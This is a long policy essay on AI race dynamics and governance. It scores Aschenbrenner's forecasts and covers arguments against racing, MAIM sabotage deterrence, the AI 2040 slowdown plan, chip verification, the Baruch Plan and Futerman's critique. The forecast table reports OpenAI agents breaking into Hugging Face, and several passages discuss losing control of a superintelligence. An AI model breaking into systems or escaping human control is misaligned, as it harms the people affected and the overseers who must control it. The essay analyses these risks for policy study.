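Most of Aschenbrenner's dated predictions come from the chapter on The Project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the introduction, he also forecast that AI would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 and thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027.

| Prediction | His date | Record to December 2026 | Verdict |
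|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats people with PhDs at solving problems | 2025 or 2026 | The best models score well above human experts on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science | Fulfilled |
| AI earns big technology companies over $100 billion a year | 2025 or 2026 | Nvidia has passed this by selling data center chips, but he may have meant AI products | Partly fulfilled |
| AI gives a frightening demonstration | Before The Project | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | Partly fulfilled |
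| A somber Washington asks whether it needs a Manhattan Project for AGI | 2026 or 2027 | The commission asked for one in 2024, but the 2026 debate was mostly about jobs and wealth | Partly fulfilled |
| Open models lag a couple of years behind the best | As AGI gets closer | The best Chinese open models are months behind | Failed so far |
| AI can do an AI researcher's work and widely automates software engineering | 2027 or 2028 | Companies are building the necessary data centers | Not yet due |
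| The leading labs merge | 2027 or 2028 | They still compete | Not yet due |
| Congress provides trillions of dollars | 2027 or 2028 | The White House requested $1.2 billion for an office that would support Genesis | Not yet due |
| Democracies form an AGI coalition | 2027 or 2028 | Pax Silica covers supply chains, not a joint AGI project | Not yet due |
| Researchers move to a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | No public sign of a move | Not yet due |
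| The intelligence explosion is under way | 2028 or 2029 | | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence exists | 2030 | Agencies use the word for ordinary AI | Not yet due |

Aschenbrenner's clearest success is his forecast for GPQA. When he wrote, the best model scored about 60% and human experts about 80%, and he expected AI to master the test within one or two model generations. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* gives a score of 94.3% for a Google model by May 2026. A test score doesn't show that AI can do everything a scientist does, but he had predicted only "raw problem-solving smarts".

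He also foresaw the scale of investment. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers over four years. But he thought the money would need government involvement, and so far private investors have supplied most of it. That counts against his political forecast, because it gives Washington one less reason to take over.

His forecast about open models also matters for The Project. A merged American lab could keep its own best models secret, but Chinese companies would still publish models only months behind. The government would have much less of a monopoly than he imagined.

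The political predictions are harder to score because none of the main ones is due yet. One setback that *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* describes concerns the Persian Gulf. Aschenbrenner had asked rhetorically whether anyone would have done the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates. In November 2025 the Trump administration approved the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to companies there and in Saudi Arabia. A government planning to gather AI development at guarded American sites would probably not have approved that sale.

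The lack of preparation is weaker evidence against the forecast if it predicts that Washington will act suddenly. Suppose someone had thought there was a 50% chance of The Project starting by the end of 2028. They expected a 60% chance of clear preparations by now, such as merger talks or a large budget request, if The Project were coming, and a 10% chance if it weren't. Seeing none should lower their estimate to about 31%. But if they thought Washington would act at the last moment, and so expected only a 20% chance of early preparations even if The Project were coming, their estimate should fall only to about 47%.

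These figures are invented, but Aschenbrenner is closer to the second view. He expects the government to act slowly at first and then all at once, as it did in the pandemic. This makes his forecast hard to test before its deadline. It will be hard to judge even then, because he predicted "some form" of government AGI project, and officials could apply the words "super intelligence" to almost any AI program. A fair test would be whether, by the end of 2028, the government directs the training of the most advanced American models, with the leading labs working jointly.

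## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, written a month after the commission's report, Katzke and Futerman argue that the two assumptions that make a race to superintelligence look necessary also give a government that believes them strong reasons not to race. The assumptions are that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival. Many other critics of a national AGI project instead doubt that superintelligence is near or that China is racing to build it.

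Katzke and Futerman's argument starts from the racers' own beliefs, so it has little force against people who don't hold them. If AI strengthens armies gradually, rivals can keep up, and nobody has much reason to race or to attack whoever is ahead. Katzke and Futerman think the United States can keep a general technological advantage over China without trying to reach superintelligence first.

### The dangers of being ahead

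Nuclear powers avoid attacking one another because the victim could retaliate. In 1990 Washington and Moscow jointly declared that they wanted to remove the incentive for a first strike by giving priority to weapons that could survive one. A superintelligence that could find every submarine would end this mutual deterrence. Officials in Beijing and Moscow can read Aschenbrenner's claim that a superintelligence could do so, and Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand.

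China would have options between surrender and all-out nuclear war. It might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against American data centers and chip plants, betting that Washington would not risk its own cities by escalating. It would need to act before the project was finished, since the assumption is that nobody could deter a country that already had superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. That is evidence of what players find plausible, but real governments may be more cautious.

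The second danger is losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but argue that a decisive military advantage makes the danger worse in two ways. First, an AI that could defeat every other army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Second, AI would have to improve extremely fast to give one country such an advantage, because otherwise rivals would catch up or intervene. At that speed, safety methods that worked on one generation of systems might fail on the next, with little time to invent new ones.

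The third danger is that even a controlled superintelligence could let a few people seize power in the United States, so winning the race might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

### Three ways to race without provoking an attack

Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States could race without a serious risk of war only if one of three conditions held, and they reject all three.

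China might not understand what superintelligence could do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) replies that in that case China isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either. This reply works less well against someone who wants to get far ahead before China understands. The paper says China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but concludes that Washington should avoid provoking it. Beijing would find it hard to overlook a project that needed trillions of dollars from Congress.

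Katzke and Futerman think such a large project would be too conspicuous for the United States to hide how close it was. If Chinese spies can get into the project, China can copy the work and keep pace, but if they can't, China may conclude that only an attack will stop the project.

Finally, China might hold off on attacking because it thought it could win, but a race that close would leave no safety margin. Yet a country with a one-in-four chance of winning might well keep competing rather than attack a nuclear power, and the leader might still have a few months to spend on safety. Katzke and Futerman show that a longer lead makes an attack more tempting, but they don't show that every useful lead would provoke one.

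How long a lead China would tolerate also depends on what it expects to happen if it loses the race. Suppose China values its present independence at 1, life under American dominance at 0.3 and nuclear war at 0. Suppose also that an attack would either stop the American project or start a nuclear war. China would then do better to attack unless it put the chance of nuclear war above 70%. If it trusted American promises enough to value losing at 0.9, a chance of war above 10% would deter it. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why reassuring a rival can matter as much as threatening it.

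### Whether governments would really attack

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a country would attack a rival to stop it from building superintelligence. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. An attack might fail to destroy the rival's program. And it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with another nuclear power over work that looked harmless.

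Critics of racing point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than let the Soviet Union improve its position. President Kennedy put the chance of escalation to nuclear war at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. Yet American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear program in 1963 and 1964, when China had no bomb to retaliate with, and decided against it. They could accept a Chinese bomb because it would not make American weapons useless, whereas superintelligence might.

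Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a government could see its rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion. They also worry that an AI race would make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. If he is right, the main reason for a preventive attack is mistaken, but leaders who believed it might attack anyway. They would also find it hard to check whether they were wrong, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles.

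### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. People who consider a race unavoidable often have the prisoner's dilemma in mind instead. In that game, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back.

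They illustrate this with a set of payoffs. For either country, these are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

The paper's printed table has to be read with the column player's payoff first in each pair, the reverse of the usual order. In the usual order, a country would get 2 for holding back alone and 0 for racing alone. Holding back would then be better whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma.

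Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, because it pays nothing if the rival races. Racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. So holding back is better if

10*p* > 1 + *p*,

which means *p* > 1/9. A country would need to be only about 11% confident in its rival, which is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

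This result depends heavily on the payoff for racing while the rival holds back, which is 2. If it were 12, each country would do better by racing, whether the rival held back (12 against 10) or raced (1 against 0). Both would race and get 1 each, though they could have had 10 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and even complete confidence that the rival would hold back would not change either country's choice.

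Katzke and Futerman keep the payoff for racing alone low because they expect racing to lead to war, loss of control or tyranny. But much of the pressure to neglect safety comes from having a rival close behind. A country whose rival had stopped could take its time, so it would be less likely to lose control than in a two-sided race. The rival might still attack, but mainly if it found out. A leader who expected to keep the cheating secret might reasonably think racing alone was worth more than 10.

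*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause to make their AI as safe as possible. It does not assume in advance which game the countries are playing. Each country's best choice depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad losing control would be compared with the benefit of a safe win.

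In the model, both countries pause if they consider a catastrophe bad enough, and both race if they fear a rival's victory more, especially when they are almost level. Between these extremes, the model sometimes produces a trust dilemma. It can also produce a leader that pauses while the country behind keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. This last outcome complicates Aschenbrenner's argument, because the leader's caution gives its rival a chance to get ahead.

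The model also suggests that certainty about reaching superintelligence encourages racing. Convincing officials that superintelligence is coming soon could therefore make restraint harder, unless they are also convinced that it is dangerous. Roussel and colleagues concede that the conditions for a pause currently look limited. They think expert statements and opinion polls show that fear of losing control is growing, though the outcome in their model depends on how much the leaders fear it.

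### When a government would race anyway

Katzke and Futerman also describe a government that races knowing the risk. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it in a way that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and then either lose control of it or have the United States at its mercy. American officials consider those two outcomes equally bad, so they race because they prefer a 10% chance of disaster to a 20% chance.

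Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. For humanity as a whole, holding back would then leave a 2% risk to survival (10% of 20%), compared with 10% from racing. Racing would halve the danger to the United States but make the danger to humanity five times as great. Racing would be safer for humanity only if China were more than 50% likely to lose control.

Katzke and Futerman do not expect governments to put humanity ahead of their own survival, and don't think holding back requires it. If inspections convinced American officials that the chance of a Chinese superintelligence was below 10%, holding back would be better for the United States too. The example also leaves out war. If racing added a 15% chance of a ruinous war with China, American officials should already prefer to hold back.

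### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* offered another answer to the same danger. Its authors were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They also thought a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke America's rivals, but they expected those rivals to sabotage the project, and wanted to turn that threat into a stable system of deterrence. They called this system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

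Under MAIM, a country that detected a threatening project might begin with covert sabotage, such as interfering with a training run. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centers. Starting small would give the other side a chance to back down. The main trigger would be fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that MAIM could work even if nobody could prove who was responsible for the sabotage, because it threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation.

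MAIM works only if AI projects stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting them in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, while Harris and Harris want an American project to be as secure as possible. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* suggests that supporters of MAIM might decide against the highest level of cybersecurity and build data centers in remote places, so that attacks would kill fewer people. But Chinese hackers who can get in to disable a model may also be able to steal it.

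The trigger for sabotage is another weak point. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, argues that AI will take over research gradually, so there may be no clear moment when a country has gone far enough to justify sabotage. A foreign government would also struggle to see what was happening inside a lab. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that the threat of sabotage would force rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

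Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to react. They also think a vague line can deter. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a lab could hand its research over to AI without any change visible from outside.

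Sabotage might also fail to stop a determined country. A lab that discovered a corrupted training run could restart it from an earlier saved version. Abecassis writes that the computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND write that a country loses its program whether it gives up or a rival destroys it. It may therefore see little to lose by trying.

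Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful, because a country would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow its research. If it continued and refused to negotiate, other countries would know its intentions and could justifiably consider stronger measures. But such measures could easily start the war that MAIM's supporters want to avoid. Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that the danger comes from the race itself and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

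Delaney, who had earlier criticized MAIM with Peter Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, later estimated that it has about a 25% chance of restraining the United States. This figure is the product of three estimates. Delaney thinks China is about 70% likely to believe that a lone American superintelligence would leave it almost powerless. If China does believe this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it will respond with attacks that delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down.

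The same estimates imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down (70% × 60% × 40%). That would be a confrontation between nuclear powers, though not necessarily a nuclear war. All these figures are one analyst's judgments.

Some researchers at RAND would rather make countries less vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. They draw on the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could survive a first strike helped stabilize the rivalry by reducing the pressure to launch one. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. Restraint and reassurance matter because a frightened rival cannot stop a project resilient enough to survive an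 attack.

### A negotiated slowdown to 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a plan for avoiding the disasters in that scenario. The new work, *AI 2040*, is also a scenario, but it describes a policy the group recommends, called Plan A. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

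Plan A gives up the lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety. It makes all AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Plan A argues that whoever wins a race is unlikely to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone. It also uses a form of deterrence, in which countries deliberately remain able to destroy one another's computing power.

Under Plan A, AI development continues under supervision. According to the news summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI advances rapidly in the early 2030s and then pauses in the middle of the decade, when models are as capable as human geniuses. Researchers use the pause to work on alignment before anyone deploys such models by the million. Co-author Thomas Larsen said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wants progress spread over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Aschenbrenner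 had suggested a delay of about six months.

The plan is meant to preserve the benefits of AI. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, told Semafor. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the plan for a podcast, note that the economy would still grow extraordinarily fast during the slowdown.

The deal with China is the hardest part to believe. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, calls the joint regulatory system its linchpin. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that two countries can fear the same disaster without agreeing on how to avoid it. They would still have to settle who keeps the technological lead, who inspects sites linked to the military and how to share the gains. He argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs.

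China has clear reasons to accept a deal, since it would gain access to American research and escape a race in which it has fewer chips. The United States would be giving up a lead of about six months and a larger advantage in computing power. A president would probably agree only if losing control of AI seemed more frightening than losing that advantage. Plan A's timing makes agreement harder, because the deal comes a year before superintelligence would have arrived, when Aschenbrenner expects treaties to be least stable. Plan A itself favors earlier action by governments.

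### What verification would have to detect

Verification can make an agreement hold even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that, in the version of the game where racing alone has a payoff of 12, inspectors catch a cheater with probability *d*, early enough for the other country to start racing too. A cheater who is caught gets only 1. If the rival is honest, the expected payoff from cheating is 12(1 − *d*) + *d*. This is less than the 10 from keeping the agreement if *d* is above 2/11, or about 18%.

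| Payoff for cheating undetected | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 12 | 18% |
| 30 | 69% |
| 100 | 91% |

This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification needn't be perfect, but it has to be much better if the payoff for cheating is large. Someone who thinks superintelligence would bring permanent world dominance will put that payoff near the bottom of the table, among the largest payoffs.

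The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to confirm that a country is complying may also reveal information that endangers its security. Katzke and Futerman think an agreement on superintelligence could largely avoid this problem if countries kept the largest training clusters separate from the data centers that run military systems.

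That separation already looks difficult. Companies build the most advanced models for ordinary customers and also sell them to the Pentagon. A data center that runs models for customers could also be used to train a forbidden one. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder still if developers could spread training across many sites.

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Satellites can spot a very large data center, but several smaller ones working together may be harder to notice, so tracking chips from the factory is probably easier. A chip could also report its approximate location by answering coded messages, although someone who extracted its secret key could fake the answers.

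Plan A aims to keep 98.5% of chips at audited sites. The tracked chips would then have about 66 times as much computing power as the missing ones, if all were equally powerful. A training run that took all the tracked chips one month would take all the missing ones about five and a half years. The missing chips would probably also have many owners. But a long official pause would give a secret project time to catch up, and the project could learn what to do from public research. *Additional research for Plan A* reports substantial remaining uncertainty about covert projects and how to detect them.

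Inspectors would also have to know what the tracked chips were doing. One method is to record a data center's traffic and repeat a random sample of its calculations to see whether they match what the operator declared. If 1% of the recorded work were forbidden, checking 300 random samples would have a 95% chance of finding some of it. This method assumes that the records are complete. Repeating the calculations could also expose users' data or a company's methods.

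The hardware firm Amodo is building a small pilot of such a system, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Another company, Lucid Computing, has set up test equipment for a government-funded team to attack. These projects work with racks of chips, but an agreement would have to cover whole data centers in countries that don't trust each other.

Proving that a country has no hidden AI development is harder still, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, lists this among the main challenges. A country can show inspectors every data center on its list, but it can't easily show that there are no others. Small experiments that lead to better algorithms might use too little computing power to attract attention. Whistleblowers could help, though they would take greater risks in China than in the United States.

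Even if inspections reliably detected secret training runs, political leaders would still have to confront the countries responsible. The website Algorism praises Plan A as the best blueprint anyone has published but considers people's conduct its weakest point. Katzke and Futerman also regard political will as a bigger obstacle than technology.

Developing the verification technology for Plan A would take one to two years, so governments would have to start work on it before they were sure they needed an agreement. The plan also assumes that it will be about ten years before anyone can assemble computing power that inspectors can't track. Counted from the 2029 deal, that period would end in 2039, a year before superintelligence arrives in the scenario.

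## Whose survival is at stake: the proposals compared

Whether governments would accept inspections of their AI projects depends partly on what they think they are protecting. In his doctoral thesis, the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears studied earlier cases in which governments could try to protect everyone or concentrate on protecting themselves. He defended the thesis in October 2022, according to Lecavalier (2023), though Gideon Futerman dates it to 2023. Futerman later based his criticism of Aschenbrenner's essay on Sears's thesis.

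### Sears on why states fail to protect humanity

Sears asked why states so rarely take extraordinary action against dangers that could end civilization. The abstract of his thesis, reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, lists three case studies: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942-1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968-1972), and AI (since 2014). He also looked more briefly at other dangers, including the ozone hole, nuclear winter and global warming.

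Sears used the term "macrosecuritization failure" for cases in which someone with a reasonable claim to authority presents a danger as a threat to humanity's survival and offers a way out, but states do too little to remove the danger. He found that the outcome depends on the great powers, because no world government can act on humanity's behalf. The great powers can agree on strong measures if they accept that the danger threatens everyone. If each thinks mainly about its own survival, it fears its rivals more than the danger and gives priority to its power over them.

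Sears gave three conditions that decide which view wins: how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups have influence over the state and what they want, and what political leaders believe about threats. Only the last depends mainly on ideas. Writers and scientists therefore have some influence under Sears's theory, but a better argument may not be enough. When one great power is catching up with another, leaders may think in national terms whatever anyone tells them.

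His definition also makes the finding look stronger than it is, because a case counts as a failure only if the danger remains. Governments sometimes reduce a shared danger for selfish reasons, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 when they limited their missiles largely to make themselves safer. Rivalry could also cause both the national way of thinking and the failure to cooperate, in which case changing how people talk about a danger would do little.

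The successes are hard to interpret too. Futerman, drawing on Sears, counts the ozone hole, nuclear winter, biological weapons and limits on the spread of nuclear weapons as at least partial successes for the idea of protecting humanity. But the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons program after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness, cites the limits on nuclear weapons as proof that American leadership works, because American military power ultimately backed them. Both men have a point, since most countries gave up the bomb partly out of fear of nuclear war and partly because a powerful ally protected them.

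Other scholars put less weight on what leaders say. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, studied nuclear weapons and climate change. They found that policymakers in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" such threats, a term that suggests learning to live with them instead of treating them as emergencies. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether a policy of protecting humanity would safeguard people or globalize power. Whoever speaks for humanity in an emergency may claim the right to override everyone else, as MAGIC's members would by banning all other countries' large training runs.

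### The Baruch Plan

The attempt to control atomic energy shows that a government can speak for humanity while negotiating for its own interests. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, a State Department official, endorsed a plan that J. Robert Oppenheimer had done much to shape. Under the plan, an international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The planners did not believe inspectors could reliably catch a government misusing its own plants. If only the Authority could legally run such plants, the discovery of one run by anyone else would itself be a warning.

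The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would have a large advantage.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), Baruch addressed the delegates as citizens of the world and told them they had to choose "between the quick and the dead." He kept the Authority but made the plan tougher. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Baruch thought there would be little time for debate, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

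The plan's terms were less generous than its language. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the plan required a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. The Soviet Union would have revealed secrets early, while the United States would have given up little until the end and could have abandoned the process along the way. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

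Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Measures to ensure compliance would come afterward, each country would set its own penalties, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have disarmed before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing.

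Each government asked the other to take the first risk, and each had grounds for refusing. Baruch argued that simply renouncing weapons had failed before. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons, had no means of enforcement, though the Los Alamos National Laboratory credits it with creating a strong stigma. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called Baruch's plan a device for preserving the American monopoly.

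Neither side was willing to concede much. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, American officials considered no concessions on the overall proposal. American conventional forces were demobilizing quickly, and officials saw the bomb as protection against Soviet troops in Europe. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies free of outside control.

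The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes Soviet documents showing that Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection in November 1946. But in August 1945 he had launched a crash program to build the bomb. Gromyko said forty years later he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

The UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals on 31 December 1946 by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan failed because it still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The combined American and Soviet arsenal grew from fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

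This history fits Sears's finding, since both powers put their own security first. But Baruch had presented the bomb as a threat to everyone in about the strongest possible terms, so the failure can't be blamed on a lack of appeals to humanity. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes, so fairer terms might have failed as well. They also warn against drawing too much from a single case.

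More encouragingly, less than a year after Hiroshima, the American government officially proposed giving up a weapon that no other country had. Zaidi and Dafoe think radical ideas become possible when a technology is extremely disruptive and people feel that ordinary international politics has broken down. Secretary of State James Byrnes, initially a hawk, accepted the cooperative approach after he found that having the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with Moscow.

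Futerman thinks AI should be easier to control than the bomb in one respect, because nobody yet has a superintelligence to surrender. That would remove the worst part of Baruch's problem, but an agreement could still require the United States to give up its lead in models and chips before it was sure that China was complying. Zaidi and Dafoe say AI is harder to control in other ways, because private companies develop it, the economy already depends on it, and outsiders can't check on it as easily. A country with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and retaliate gains little from building more, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful.

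But they thought the great powers of 2021 knew more about each other than Washington and Moscow did in 1946, and had less directly opposed interests.

### Futerman's criticism of Aschenbrenner

Futerman published *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) in July, a month after the essay it criticizes. He argues that Aschenbrenner makes the same choice Sears found dangerous by treating superintelligence as a matter of national survival. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and only 6 of "humanity". Of its 7 uses of "existential", he found that 3 refer to an existential race with China and only 1 clearly refers to the risk AGI poses to humanity.

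These counts give some indication of the essay's emphasis but are weaker evidence of what it proposes, because "national security" is also the ordinary name for the officials and agencies that Aschenbrenner expects to take charge. Someone who opposed the takeover would also have to use the phrase often. Baruch's speech never uses it, so a word count would classify his plan as firmly about humanity's survival, even though the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working.

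A proposal can also express concern for humanity without using the word. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter of Situational Awareness on competition with China, "national security" appears four times, counting a heading and a footnote, and "humanity" only twice. But "self-destruction" appears five times and "safety" eleven. The chapter uses "existential" once for the danger that AGI will lead to new means of mass death, once for a struggle that brings the whole world close to destruction, and once for a challenge to American national security.

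Aschenbrenner comes closer to treating humanity as the thing to protect in his chapter on China than in his conclusion, which mentions a duty to the free world and to all of humanity. Futerman wrote that the conclusion came closest. In the China chapter, Aschenbrenner writes that humanity barely avoided destroying itself in the Cold War, and that AGI could put far worse weapons within reach of terrorists. The threat in this passage is mostly people with new weapons, but a little later he adds the separate danger that nobody will be able to control the AI.

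Aschenbrenner's ranking of his own concerns gives Futerman better evidence. The scenario that worries Aschenbrenner most is China or another adversary stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion. He also sums up his outlook in three principles: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and the job must not be botched. Only the third readily covers a danger to humanity. Futerman is right that the essay puts the nation first, but he goes too far when he suggests that humanity hardly features in it.

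### Whether the essay helps cause a race

Futerman's more serious charge is that the essay helps bring about the race it predicts. If officials believe America's survival depends on reaching superintelligence first, they will race even if nobody is racing against them. Those who call for restraint will then lose influence, as the scientists who wanted international control of the atomic bomb did after 1945.

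Futerman thinks experts have real power over how governments see such dangers. Scientists helped persuade governments to act on the ozone hole, and people from the AI safety community already hold posts in government and at RAND. Aschenbrenner compares his own circle to Szilard, Oppenheimer and the physicist Edward Teller. Futerman replies that Szilard and Oppenheimer helped create the bomb and then failed to make it safe, and that Teller later spread false claims about Soviet capabilities.

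One reader agreed with many of Aschenbrenner's factual claims but thought the essay seemed designed to make its forecast come true. Another objected that claims such as the inevitability of The Project are either true or false, and that critics should show why the claims are wrong instead of complaining about their effect. Both can be right, since people's belief in a forecast can help make it accurate.

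Events since 2024 give Futerman's charge only modest support. The essay influenced conversation in Washington, but nobody has shown that it influenced the commission, and the government has not started The Project. Private investors have so far paid most of the cost of developing AGI, which undercuts another of his arguments. He suggested that AGI might cost so much that only a frightened government would pay for it, so that without the alarm it would arrive later and a pause would require little sacrifice.

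However, a secret project could make the alarm harder to resist. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that people are slower to accept frightening claims about a technology they know from experience. People get that experience from published research and open models. If the government moved the best AI into classified work, the public would have little to compare with what officials said about it. The paper also predicts that people will accept frightening claims more readily when their country is already competing with another.

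### The replies

Stephen Clare, who has written on technology competition, made the most substantial reply to Futerman. He objected that Futerman wrote as if governments were choosing between stories, when they respond to incentives. If, as Aschenbrenner argued, each side would be tempted to break a treaty and win, describing superintelligence as a threat to humanity will not remove that temptation.

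Futerman admitted that he had missed the paragraph in which Aschenbrenner discusses a treaty. He still thought Aschenbrenner dismissed the idea far too quickly and assumed too much about how states behave. A state that mainly wants to be safe might prefer a stable agreement, while one that wants to dominate would not. Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner was too dismissive of cooperation. But he thought Futerman also had to show that the alternative was safer overall, since an international agreement could spread dangerous technology or help an authoritarian government last forever.

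The Baruch Plan gives each of them some support. Talk of saving the world did not stop either bomb program, as Clare would expect. But Byrnes's change of mind shows that officials can revise their view of the national interest, and experts supplied the plan he turned to.

Clare also defended Aschenbrenner's motives. In Clare's reading, Aschenbrenner wants America to win in order to protect humanity's future, because he expects a free country to let different values flourish. Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are. He also speaks of the free world more often than a simple nationalist would, and wants allies to join The Project.

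In Sears's terms, the free world is larger than a nation but smaller than humanity. Futerman anticipated this defense and replied that it makes little practical difference, because both sides in the Cold War claimed to be protecting more than themselves and built the same missiles nationalists would have built. He also doubted that the American security establishment would preserve the variety of values Aschenbrenner hopes for.

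Another reader pointed to a disagreement about alignment. Aschenbrenner thinks a few extra months might be enough to make superintelligence safe. If he is right, an American lead could protect both the country and humanity. Someone who expects alignment to take decades has to choose between the two. Much of the apparent difference in loyalty is therefore a disagreement about how hard alignment is.

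### Ordinary politics as a third option

Futerman said the biggest mistake in the replies was assuming that, if a treaty would be unstable, the only alternative is to treat AI as a matter of national survival. Governments manage most technologies without declaring an emergency. They set standards, require tests, make companies liable for harm and argue about the costs. Much of AI safety researchers' work already takes this form. Futerman thinks an emergency would endanger it, because officials who believe the country's survival is at stake will see testing as a delay.

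This option is easy to overlook because both sides of the debate talk about survival. It also covers some of what Aschenbrenner wants, such as government help protecting model weights.

Ordinary politics is slow, and a rule that takes three years to pass will not help much if an intelligence explosion takes one. Policymakers may also reject the rule, as Amodei found when they turned down even modest proposals. Some readers of Futerman's essay therefore favored approaching national security officials, who might persuade Republicans who ignored everyone else. But officials who learned about AI as a weapon could well conclude that they needed to have it first.

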